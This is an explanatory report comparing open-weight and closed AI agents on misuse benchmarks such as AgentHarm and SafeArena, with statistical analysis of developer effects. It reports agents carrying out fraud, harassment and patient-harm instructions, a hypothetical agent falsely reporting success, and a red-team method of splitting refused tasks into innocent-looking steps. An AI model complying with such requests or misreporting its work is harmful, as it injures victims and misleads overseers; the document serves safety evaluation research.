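# Open weights or developer safety practice: which better predicts whether an AI agent carries out harmful requests

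## What is being compared when agents are tested on harmful requests?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a computer terminal, over several steps. People use agents to write software, book travel and answer customers, but some also ask them to run a fraud, harass someone or break into a computer. Some agents decline nearly every such request, while others attempt them. People commonly explain this difference either by whether the public can download the agent's model or by how carefully the developer trained and tested it.

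### How an agent works and how a misuse test runs

A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by writing a program that calls it in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

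*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or content filters. Testers always run a system, even when they publish the score under the model's name. Because results may depend a good deal on the set-up, Bengio and colleagues want evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task and the criteria for success.

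A misuse test gives an agent a harmful task in a setting where it can't do real damage. The evaluation company Arena published one in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations between people and AI and picked 735 requests that a model ought to refuse. The requests covered cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 models, about 55,000 runs in all, in a sandbox with no connection to the internet or real accounts. Other models then graded each run on whether the agent had helped.

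Other tests give the agent a fuller environment to act in. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests web-browsing agents on working imitations of four sites: a discussion forum, a shop, a code-hosting platform and a shop's back office. It pairs each of 250 harmful tasks with a similarly worded harmless one. An agent might have to post an abusive comment in one task and an innocent comment in the matching task.

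The grading method can change which agent appears to carry out more harmful requests. Tur and colleagues used a program to compare the agent's answer or the state of the website with a reference, and they also had a language model, GPT-4o, review the record of what the agent had done. With GPT-4o as the grader, the agent built on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks and the one built on Qwen-2-VL-72B completed 27.3%. The programmed checks reversed the order, with 22.8% for the GPT-4o agent and 26.0% for the Qwen agent. GPT-4o is closed and Qwen-2-VL-72B has public weights, so whether the closed or the open model did worse in this experiment depends on the grading method.

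All of these tests concern harm that the user asks for. Research on prompt injection studies a different problem, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent mistakenly trusts them and acts against its user's interests. An agent could do well on one problem and badly on the other, and only requests from the user count here.

The comparison also starts with direct requests, which make no attempt to get around the model's refusals, and with models in the form the developer released. If the requests were designed to get around refusals, the scores would partly measure the attacker's skill. Tur and colleagues took 49 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and had a person give them to the agent again as a series of innocent-looking steps. The agent carried out all 49, after 1.26 attempts on average.

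### Refusal, compliance and harm

In this field, "compliance" usually means doing what the user asks, even if the request is harmful, whereas in most of business and law it means obeying the rules. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of how terrorists might misuse AI models, uses the word in the first sense. Harmful compliance is therefore carrying out all or part of a plainly harmful task that the user asked for. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent declines. The harm score comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024. It is the average grade for how fully an agent completed the harmful tasks, with refusals scoring near zero.

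A hypothetical example shows how these measures can differ. A user tells an agent to find the addresses of ten employees at a company, write an email that poses as the payroll office and asks for their passwords, send it to all ten, and save the replies. Each step is worth 0.25 points. Agent A refuses and scores 0. Agent B completes every step and scores 1. Agent C also raises no objection, but it misspells the company's name in the search, finds no addresses, writes the email anyway, and reports success without sending it. It scores 0.25 for writing the email. C was as willing as B and scored lower only because it was less competent.

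If r is the refusal rate and q is the average grade on the tasks that the agent did not refuse, and if refusals score exactly zero, the harm score is

H = (1 − r) × q.

Suppose that over ten tasks, A declines six and completes the other four, so its harm score is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. C declines none and averages 0.25, so its harm score is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. C looks safer by harm score alone, even though it never refused a task and would lose this apparent advantage if it learned to search properly.

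Real agents have behaved like C. In a sample of *SafeArena* runs graded by people rather than a model, Qwen-2-VL-72B refused 0.7% of the harmful tasks, completed 22.2%, and tried and failed at the other 77.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 64%, completed 6.2%, and tried and failed at 29.9%. A low completion rate can therefore come from refusal or from incompetence, and Tur and colleagues used the harmless twins to separate the two. Their "normalized safety score" counts only the pairs whose harmless task the agent completed, and gives the share of these in which it did not complete the harmful one. GPT-4o refused 31.4% of harmful tasks and Llama-3.2-90B only 11.4%, yet Llama had a slightly higher normalized score, 34.0 to 31.7.

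Deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement too. A model may say it has no way to send email and then explain how the user could do it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such statements of inability separately from harm-based refusals, and notes that one reply can contain both. The Combating Terrorism Center calls a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies the full content "hedged compliance". An agent may also act first and refuse later, which 凤凰网 reports happened in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test. *SafeArena* separates immediate and delayed refusals for this reason, and most of Claude's refusals there were delayed. Whether a delayed refusal prevents the harm depends on what the agent has already done.

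Repeating a request also changes the figures. Arena's fifteen models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but they complied at least once in five attempts for an average of 28.8% of requests. The higher figure is closer to what a persistent user would see.

A refusal rate is weak evidence about an agent's safety unless the requests were plainly harmful. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), which reports refusal separately from proficiency, found that most models refused almost nothing on its hard challenges. GPT-5.2 had the highest refusal rate, at 13%. The paper attributes the low rates largely to the task, which asked the agent to scout a target and plan a vulnerability assessment rather than carry one out. Security professionals do this kind of work every day, so it is hard to call an agent unsafe for agreeing to it.

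### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but people can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls or licenses.

Many people call open-weight models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think this is usually the wrong term, since most such releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. They treat openness as a spectrum that depends on what the developer releases and under what licence. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open models, produced the framework together. For predicting how an agent behaves, the useful distinction is whether the weights are public, because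 anybody can then run the model without the developer's involvement. A developer can also open a closed model later, but cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Studies can misclassify models even on whether their weights are open. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of how fetching web pages affects agents' safety, lists DeepSeek-V3 as a closed model, alongside GPT-4 and Claude. But anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) links to the download and compares the model with "other open-source models". The misclassification probably reflects how the researchers accessed the model. The models they call open-weight have at most 32 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own software, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, and a model that large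 is much easier to rent from a service.

Mislabeling DeepSeek-V3 as closed is enough to change a group average. In one experiment, Nawal and colleagues gave six models they labeled "closed" harmful requests together with a web page that argued against the harm. They graded each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. AgentHarm uses a different scale, so its scores aren't comparable with these. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers 23.1% of the time, the highest rate of the six. The group's simple average is 12.9%, and it falls to 10.9% when DeepSeek-V3 is moved to the open group. With so few models in a group, one wrong label can create or hide part of a gap between open and closed models.

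### Developer safety practice

Developer safety practice means what a developer does to reduce misuse. It has four parts, which affect an agent's behaviour in quite different ways.

Training is the first part of developer safety practice and the only part that directly changes the weights. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, show the model examples of requests it should decline, and reward it for declining them. This produces model-level refusals, which are part of the model's trained behaviour and are included when somebody downloads the weights. Pre-release testing is a search for requests that the model should refuse but does not. It changes nothing unless the developer responds by training the model further or holding back the release.

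Deployed safeguards, such as account monitoring and API-layer filters, operate while people are using the model. The provider runs these filters around the model, so someone who downloads the weights does not get them. A test run through the provider's service may therefore grade the model and its filters together. In published commitments, a developer states in advance which risks it will not accept and what it will do as it approaches them. Tse and colleagues, for example, use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Such a commitment cannot make an agent refuse a request, and is at best evidence that the developer takes the rest of its safety work seriously.

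Testing whether safety practice predicts behaviour requires describing each developer's practice before looking at the scores, rather than using the developer's name as a substitute. Scores may well cluster by company, but a company's models also share data, budgets, staff and often size, so clustering alone doesn't show that safety practice explains the scores. A name is also no help in forecasting the behaviour of a company's first model, and it stays the same when a company changes its methods between models.

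### Two hypotheses and a way to compare them

The openness hypothesis is that agents on open-weight models carry out more harmful requests than agents on closed ones, and that a forecaster can predict most of an agent's behaviour from this label. It has a public following. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) covered a new comparison of leading models as agents, and its headline ended "With Open Models Faring Worst". The practice hypothesis is that an agent's behaviour depends on how the developer trained and tested the model, and that the label adds little to a forecast once those practices are known.

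The better predictor is the one that gives the smaller error when used to guess how often an untested model will comply with harmful requests. A difference in average compliance between open-weight and closed models is not enough to establish this, since open-weight models could do worse on average and still vary so much that the label is nearly useless for predicting any one of them. Suppose that open-weight models have so far complied with 40% of harmful requests and closed models with 20%, and a new open-weight model appears. A forecaster who knows only the label guesses 40%. Another forecaster knows that the developer trained the model to refuse harmful tool use and tested the result, and that similar models have complied about 15% of the time, so guesses 15%. If the new model complies with 12% of requests, the errors are 28 points and 3 points. One model can't show which predictor is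 better, but repeating the exercise over many models and averaging the squared errors gives each predictor a score.

The models must be new because any sufficiently fine grouping will fit known scores. Giving each model its own group would fit those scores perfectly but would not help predict how the next release will score.

A factor can predict whether an agent carries out harmful requests without causing it to do so. If careful developers mostly keep their weights private, openness will predict well only because it correlates with how careful the developer is, and that prediction will fail when a careful developer publishes its weights. The informative cases are therefore open-weight models with thorough safety training and closed models with very little.

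## Did the first tests find a divide between open and closed models?

The first large comparison found no clear divide between open and closed models, as the most and least compliant models both had public weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues published it in October 2024, along with AgentHarm, the benchmark they built for it. Later tests of the same generation of models had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

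### How AgentHarm works

AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, each a plainly malicious request that takes several tool calls to carry out. Andriushchenko and colleagues expanded these to 440 by varying each one. The tasks cover 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment, drugs and disinformation.

The tools are simulated. If an agent calls the email tool, for example, a program returns a confirmation, but no email is sent. This makes the test safe and easy to repeat, but less realistic. Tur and colleagues built *SafeArena* partly because they thought synthetic tools limited what such tests could show about agents on real websites.

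People wrote the grading criteria for each task, and the agent's harm score is the fraction of those criteria it meets. A language model helps with the grading. The grader also records whether the agent refused, but this isn't used to calculate the harm score. An agent that refuses scores near zero because it meets hardly any of the criteria.

As in *SafeArena*, every harmful task has a harmless counterpart, which shows how well an agent does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

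### The extremes were both open-weight

Andriushchenko and colleagues gave direct requests to 15 models, including two that anyone can download, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, had a harm score of 82.2% and refused 1.1% of the requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a harm score of 4.3% and refused 91.2%. The closed models' harm scores all fell between these two, from 62.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 7.4% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The paper's text gives Llama's refusal rate as 88.3% rather than the 91.2% in its table, but both figures are at least 87 points above Mistral's.

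Results varied by 78 points among open-weight models and by 55 points among closed models, so knowing only whether a model was open or closed would not have predicted its result precisely.

The main reason to doubt this result is that Llama 3.1's harm score understates its tendency to comply with harmful requests. The model struggled with the format that AgentHarm required for tool calls, and scored only 39 to 45% on the harmless tasks.

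The formula H = (1 − r) × q gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Llama 405B had a harm score of 4.3% and a refusal rate of 91.2%, so its average grade on the tasks it did not refuse was about 49%, or 37% if the refusal rate was really 88.3%. Mistral's average was 83%. If Llama had refused nothing and kept the same average, its harm score would have been between 37% and 49%. Incompetence therefore explains a good part of the gap in harm scores between the two models, and refusals explain the rest. This estimate is approximate because Llama may have accepted the easier tasks.

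The refusal rate addresses the doubt better, because an agent can refuse without being good at using tools. Llama refused about nine requests in ten, and Mistral about one in ninety. The grader may have counted some statements of inability as refusals, but the harmless tasks are a check on this, because a model that often "refuses" those is not responding to harm.

### Two reruns of AgentHarm

The HAL team at Princeton University, which runs a public leaderboard for AI agents, repeated the test on six models and published the results for both halves in *AgentHarm Benchmark*. Each refusal rate is a whole number divided by 176, so the team probably used four versions of each of the 44 base tasks in the public test set. Running the harmful half on all six models cost about $24.

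| Model | Weights | Harm score | Refused, harmful tasks | Average grade when not refusing | Score on harmless tasks | Refused, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 7.5% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 27.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 11.6% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 75.4% | 7.4% |
| o1 | Closed | 13.9% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 78.0% | 4.0% |
| o1-mini | Closed | 15.0% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 59.6% | 5.1% |
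| GPT-4o | Closed | 46.6% | 47.2% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 61.0% | 16.5% | 71.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |

Llama 405B again had the lowest harm score, and again this was partly due to incompetence, since it scored only 27% on the harmless tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful tasks was the second highest, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It also refused 13% of the harmless tasks, more than any other model. Llama's refusal rate was 67 points higher on harmful tasks than on harmless ones, the same gap as o1-mini's. The gap was 47 points for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-4o mini. Llama therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and much better than GPT-4o mini, the most widely compliant OpenAI model in the test.

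The Princeton results cannot be generalized to open-weight models as a group because only one of the six models tested was open-weight. They do confirm that Llama's original result was not a fluke and that closed models differ widely. Refusal rates for the four OpenAI models ranged from 16 to 76%.

Wang, Han and colleagues published a larger rerun, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, in 2026. They ran AgentHarm's 44 public base tasks on models released in 2024 and 2025, and listed results for 18 of the models. They reported safety scores, which the table below converts back to harm scores by subtracting each from one.

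| Model | Developer | Weights | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mistral | Open | 76% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral | Open | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | Closed | 69% |
| Mistral Nemo | Mistral | Open | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Open | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | Closed | 58% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Closed | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Closed | 40% |
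| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | Open | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Open | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Closed | 38% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | Closed | 25% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | Closed | 24% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | Closed | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | Open | 22% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | Closed | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Open | 11% |

The pattern was the same as in 2024. Open-weight models are at both ends, with Mistral's at the top and Llama 3.1 at the bottom. The eight open-weight models average 49% and the ten closed ones 40%, a gap of 9 points, while each group spans at least 50 points. The gap also depends on the version of Mistral Large, which the paper does not specify. Mistral has published the weights since version 2 but not those of the first version. If Wang and colleagues ran the first version, the gap shrinks to 2 points.

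The lowest harm scores in the table need the same caution as Llama 405B's score, because a failed attempt counts as safe. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, Llama 3.1 8B produced usable output on only 116 of 300 items, the fewest of 22 models. It probably has the lowest harm score because it was the least able to use tools, but without refusal rates there is no way to tell how often it refused. Llama 3.3 70B has nearly three times the harm score of Llama 3.1 70B, its predecessor of the same size. The newer model may have refused less, used the tools better, or both.

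Competence can't fully explain these scores, however. Wang and colleagues also tested the models in chat, using forbidden questions wrapped in three published methods of getting around refusals. Across 19 models, safety on that test had a rank correlation of 0.72 with safety on AgentHarm, after adjusting for each model's scores on two knowledge tests. The chat test involves no tools, so poor tool use could not have produced this correlation. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they accounted for several models coming from the same developer.

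### The same model refuses less as an agent

In 2024, most evidence about refusals came from chat. Developers trained models to decline harmful questions and tested them mainly by asking such questions. It was not obvious that a model trained this way would also decline harmful tasks when it could use a browser.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, directly compared chat with browser use. They assembled 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent and paired each with a chat request for the same harm. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version tells the agent to send such an email to a specific address. They built imitation websites for 77 of the tasks so that no message or post reached the public.

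GPT-4o went along with 12% of the direct requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Kumar and colleagues counted attempts rather than successes, so the increase does not come from the agent's skill. Some of it may come from the wording, because they had to add details such as a name and an address to the browser tasks, but the 62-point difference is far too large for those details to explain.

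GPT-4o is a closed model from a developer that had put a lot of work into refusals, yet as a browser agent it attempted about three quarters of the harmful tasks. Neither private weights nor safety training aimed at chat prevented this. To predict how agents behave, a description of developer safety practice has to cover whether the developer trained and tested the model on tool use, rather than rely on a good record in chat.

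### Web agents in SafeArena

Of the early tests, *SafeArena* (March 2025) seems to support the openness hypothesis most. Tur and colleagues tested three closed and two open-weight models, all able to read screenshots. The 250 harmful tasks are divided equally among misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. People wrote 150, and GPT-4o mini helped draft the other 100. Each agent received the whole request at once and started from the site's home page.

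The completion rates below come from the programmed checks and cover all the tasks. A language model judged the refusals.

| Model | Weights | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 21.2% | 7.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 34.4% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 18.4% | 14.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Open | 8.4% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
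| Qwen-2-VL 72B | Open | 24.4% | 26.0% | 0.7% |

The two open-weight models completed slightly more of the harmful tasks than of the harmless ones. Tur and colleagues looked at individual runs and found mundane reasons for such reversals. In one pair of tasks, the harmful product was near the top of a list, while the agent had to scroll to find the harmless one.

Tur and colleagues counted refusals a second way, using a judge designed only to detect them. Refusal rates changed by up to seven percentage points and GPT-4o mini now ranked above GPT-4o, but the two open-weight models still had the lowest rates, at 14.0% and 0.8%.

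In *SafeArena*, every closed model refused more often than every open-weight one. But the test covered only five models, two of them open-weight, and those two would rank lowest by chance one time in ten even if openness had nothing to do with refusing. They came from Meta and Alibaba, so the result could just as well reflect how those companies trained them.

Meta's results are especially hard to explain by either open weights or developer, because two of its open-weight models had very different refusal rates. Llama 3.1 405B refused 80 to 91% of harmful tasks in AgentHarm, while Llama 3.2 90B refused 11% in *SafeArena*. The web setting probably accounts for some of the difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88% of harmful tasks in the Princeton rerun and 64% in *SafeArena*, and GPT-4o refused 47% and 31%. The gap between the Llama models is much larger, which suggests that the models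 themselves also differed, though only a test of both on the same tasks could settle it.

### A benchmark on which closed models did better

One early benchmark found a general advantage for closed models. In *Agent-SafetyBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran 16 agents through 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments and trained a model to label each run safe or unsafe. They concluded that proprietary agents had "clear advantages over open-source agents in general". The eight closed models behaved safely in 46% of cases on average, compared with 31% for the eight open-weight models. Only one closed model, GPT-4o mini, scored below the best open-weight model.

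In most of these cases, however, the user does not request anything harmful. In one, the user asks for the current infection rate. The agent has one tool that fetches a false statistic and another that checks the source, and it fails if it reports the figure without checking. In others, the agent guesses which "John" should receive an email, or switches off every fire alarm when asked. These are careless mistakes, and a more capable agent will make fewer of them whether or not it is willing to carry out harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents scored higher than weaker ones in the same series. Four of the eight open-weight models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Without them, the open-weight average rises from 31% to 35%, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

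The closed models' advantage is less consistent in the parts of the benchmark that come closer to harmful compliance. One category covers breaches of law or ethics, such as helping to transport contraband. Llama 3.1 405B behaved safely in 32.8% of those cases, GPT-4o in 28.8% and GPT-4o mini in 13.2%. All three Claude models did better than these. Another category consists of requests for harmful text and involves no tools. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 98.8% and 97.2% there, ahead of GPT-4o at 95.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 84.8%. Most of the prompts in that category use known tricks to bypass refusals, so it does not measure direct requests either.

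*Agent-SafetyBench* is therefore good evidence that closed models of 2024 were more careful with tools, but much weaker evidence that they were less willing to help with a crime, which AgentHarm tests more directly.

### What became of these models

Every model in AgentHarm's original comparison and all five in *SafeArena* have since been superseded. By February 2026, *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, covered GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores from 2024 and 2025 therefore show how one generation of models behaved and are too old to use for choosing a model today. Like those earlier tests, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tested 12 newer and older models in June 2026, found no "simple and consistent separation" between open and closed ones.

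Superseded models are still available, though. *LPS-Bench* included Llama 3.1 8B and 70B a year and a half after Meta released them, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* included Llama 3.3 70B, which had the worst result of the 12. Anyone who has a copy of Mistral Large 2, which had a 1.1% refusal rate, can keep running it.

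## How much of the difference does each factor account for?

In AgentHarm's original comparison, the developer's identity accounts for about 96% of the spread in harm scores, and whether the weights are open or closed accounts for about 2%. These figures come from a new calculation on the 15 direct-request scores in Andriushchenko and colleagues' table, and were not published in their paper. The 96% is partly an artefact of the method, and openness accounts for a far larger share in a larger test from 2026.

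### Share of variance

The calculation starts with the average of all the scores. The squared distances of the scores from that average add up to the total sum of squares, which measures how widely the models differ. Replacing each model's score with its group's average and repeating the sum gives the between-group sum of squares. This is the spread that would remain if every model behaved exactly like the average of its group. The share of variance, also called eta squared, is

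η² = between-group sum of squares / total sum of squares.

It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if the models within each group have identical scores.

Of AgentHarm's 15 models, ten are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and five are open-weight, two from Mistral and three from Meta. Mistral's models average about 49 points above the closed models, and Meta's about 20 points below. The five open-weight models together average (2 × 49 − 3 × 20) / 5, or about 8 points above the closed models. Openness accounts for so little of the difference because Mistral's and Meta's differences from the closed models nearly cancel out. Shares calculated from refusal rates are similar, at about 2% for openness and 90% for the developer.

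Five groups will fit 15 scores better than two groups even if the groups mean nothing. If somebody sorted n models into k groups at random, the expected share of variance would be

(k − 1) / (n − 1),

which is 1/14, or 7%, for two groups and 4/14, or 29%, for five. Openness, at 2%, does worse than random labels would on average. The developer's 96% is far above its baseline, and random sorting would produce a share that high less than once in 10,000 tries.

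### The same calculation on newer models

The AgentHarm rerun by Wang and colleagues allows a second calculation, with 18 models from eight developers.

| Developer | Weights | Models | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Open | 3 | 72.3% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 6 | 48.7% |
| Alibaba | Open | 1 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 1 | 39.0% |
| Google | Closed | 1 | 38.0% |
| Meta | Open | 3 | 31.3% |
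| Amazon | Closed | 2 | 24.5% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 1 | 19.0% |

The 18 scores average 43.8%, and their total sum of squares is 7,197. The eight open-weight models average 48.75% and the ten closed ones 39.8%, so the between-group sum for openness is

8 × (48.75 − 43.78)² + 10 × (39.8 − 43.78)² ≈ 356.

Dividing by 7,197 gives 5%, just under the 6% expected by chance. The same steps with eight developers give 4,482, or 62%.

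That 62% is much less impressive than the 96% from 2024, because the chance baseline for eight groups is 41%. Four of the eight developers have only one model, and a group of one always fits perfectly. Sorting the models into groups at random would match or beat 62% about one time in ten, so these scores alone are weak evidence that the developer matters.

Most of the remaining variation between models from the same developer comes from Meta and OpenAI, which each had both compliant and cautious models. In AgentHarm's original comparison, models from the same company behaved much alike.

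### Guessing a model from its relatives

A stricter test than the share of variance is to predict each model's score from the average score of the other models in its group. This doesn't work for a developer with only one model, because there are no other scores to average.

Predicting each of AgentHarm's 15 scores from the model's developer gives an average error of about 7 points. Predicting them from whether the model's weights are open gives an average error of about 27 points, which is worse than the 25 points from simply using the average of all the other models. Openness predicts the scores poorly because it groups Mistral's models with Meta's, so the predictions are much too low for one company and much too high for the other.

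In the rerun, 14 of the 18 models share a developer with at least one other model. For those 14, the average error is 14 points when models are grouped by developer, 21 when they are grouped by openness and 21 with no grouping. Grouping by developer has a smaller advantage in root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors. That error is 19 points by developer, 24 by openness and 23 with no grouping.

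| | AgentHarm, 15 models | Wang and colleagues, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, openness (chance) | 2% (7%) | 5% (6%) |
| Share of variance, developer (chance) | 96% (29%) | 62% (41%) |
| Average error, guessing by developer | 7 points | 14 points |
| Average error, guessing by openness | 27 points | 21 points |
| Average error, no grouping | 25 points | 21 points |

The developer's advantage as a predictor in the rerun comes entirely from Mistral, whose models have similar scores, and Amazon, whose two models differ by one point. For OpenAI's six models, the developer's average predicted scores no better than the average of all the other models, and both were off by 14 points. For Meta's models, the developer's average was the worse predictor of the two. Based on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, it predicted 16.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 61%. The prediction based on openness,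 47%, was much closer.

The fair way to test predictions about a company's first model is to hide all of that company's models at once and guess their scores from other companies' models. On the 18 scores, guesses based on openness then miss by 24 points on average, and guesses that ignore openness miss by 19. Openness predicts even less well in the 2024 data. Mistral's scores have to be guessed from Meta's, because Meta is the only other open-weight developer, and Meta's average is about 69 points too low. In these two datasets, predictions about an unknown company would be more accurate if they ignored whether the weights are public.

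### One company can reverse the openness gap

With so few developers, the average gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on which companies the testers included. In AgentHarm's original comparison, open-weight models average about 8 points above closed ones. If Mistral's models are excluded, the open-weight average falls to about 20 points below the closed average. If Meta's are excluded instead, it rises to about 49 points above.

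The rerun has more developers, but its 9-point gap still depends heavily on which ones are included. Removing Mistral puts open-weight models 5 points below closed ones, while removing Meta puts them 19 points above. The gap depends just as much on the closed developers, and grows to 22 points without OpenAI's six models.

### Why the two factors are hard to separate

In both datasets every developer sits wholly on one side. All of Mistral's models count as open-weight and all of OpenAI's as closed. Statisticians call this nesting, and it has an awkward consequence for the comparison. Anyone who knows the developer already knows whether the weights are public, so the developer's share of variance contains the openness share:

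developer share = openness share + share from differences between developers on the same side.

The developer's share is 62% in the rerun, made up of 5% for openness and 57% for differences between companies on the same side of the open-closed divide. In the original comparison it is 96%, made up of 2% and 94%. Because the developer's share includes the share for openness, it can never be the smaller of the two. The differences between companies on the same side are therefore the informative part, and they are large in both datasets.

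Nesting also means that the two factors can't be separated in the usual way, by putting both into one regression. Once the regression has a separate term for each developer, a term for openness adds nothing, because it is a combination of the developer terms. A multilevel model, which treats the developers as a sample from a larger population of companies, can still test whether open-weight developers differ from closed ones by more than developers differ in general. But the sample size for that test is the number of developers, which is five in one dataset and eight in the other.

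Five developers are too few to distinguish an effect of open weights from chance. Even if Mistral and Meta had been the two worst, a split that extreme would come up by chance one time in ten, as with the five models in *SafeArena*. In the rerun, if each of the eight developers counts equally, the four open-weight ones average 13 points above the four closed ones. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight "open", and 22 of them (31%) produce a gap at least that large in one direction or the other. The data are compatible with openness having no effect, and also with a moderate effect that differences between companies obscure.

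Separating the effect of open weights from the effect of the developer requires comparing open-weight and closed models from the same developer.

### A test in which openness accounted for half

The strongest evidence against the AgentHarm result comes from Nakao and Takemoto's *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). They had 72 models control a simulated robot in a patient's room. The robot had 11 skills, such as picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to push a patient out of bed or ignore an emergency alarm. A language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

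Nakao and Takemoto did not calculate how much of the variance openness accounts for, but it can be estimated from their averages. The closed models average about 28% and the open-weight ones about 69%. With a standard deviation of 27.8 points across all 72 models, openness accounts for about half of the variance, whereas a random split of the models would account for just over 1% on average. They also compared seven model families, such as Claude, Llama and Qwen, using a rank-based test, which implies that family accounts for about 61% of the variance in the ranks. The two figures are not on quite the same scale, but most of the difference between families here is evidently between open and closed ones.

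This is a far larger set of models than AgentHarm's, and the gap does not depend on one company. Claude models averaged 14%, Gemini 28% and GPT 37%, while Qwen averaged 63%, Gemma 64% and Llama 81%. If openness made no difference, the three closed families would have the three lowest averages of these six by chance one time in twenty. Meta's Llama models, which pulled the open-weight average down in AgentHarm, had the highest average of the six families here.

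However, the two groups differ in more than openness. Some of the open-weight models have as few as 0.6 billion parameters, too small for any developer to offer as its flagship. Among open-weight models, larger and newer ones complied less. The violation rate was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in size (on a logarithmic scale) and 13 points lower for each standard deviation increase in release date. Release date does not explain the whole gap, since closed models had lower violation rates than open-weight models released around the same time. Nobody can adjust for size in the same way, because developers of closed models rarely publish it.

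Some instructions were also less obviously harmful than AgentHarm's. One was for the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine, which a nurse might legitimately request. Models complied with instructions like this more often than with orders to steal or destroy things, so part of the violation rate comes from models failing to recognise the harm.

Another result in the study fits poorly with the practice hypothesis. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a multilevel regression to 45 open-weight models from four families, and once it included size and release date, family accounted for essentially none of the remaining variance. They call this "suggestive rather than conclusive" because there were only four families. Release date is also hard to separate from family and training. The Llama generations in the test, 3 to 3.2, all came out in 2024, and a later date can reflect better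 safety methods or anything else that changed. Still, the result means a difference between company averages need not reflect a difference in how careful the companies are.

### Other published comparisons

No published analysis includes both openness and developer in the same statistical model. Nakao and Takemoto come closest, but they test openness and model family in separate analyses, and their regression excludes closed models.

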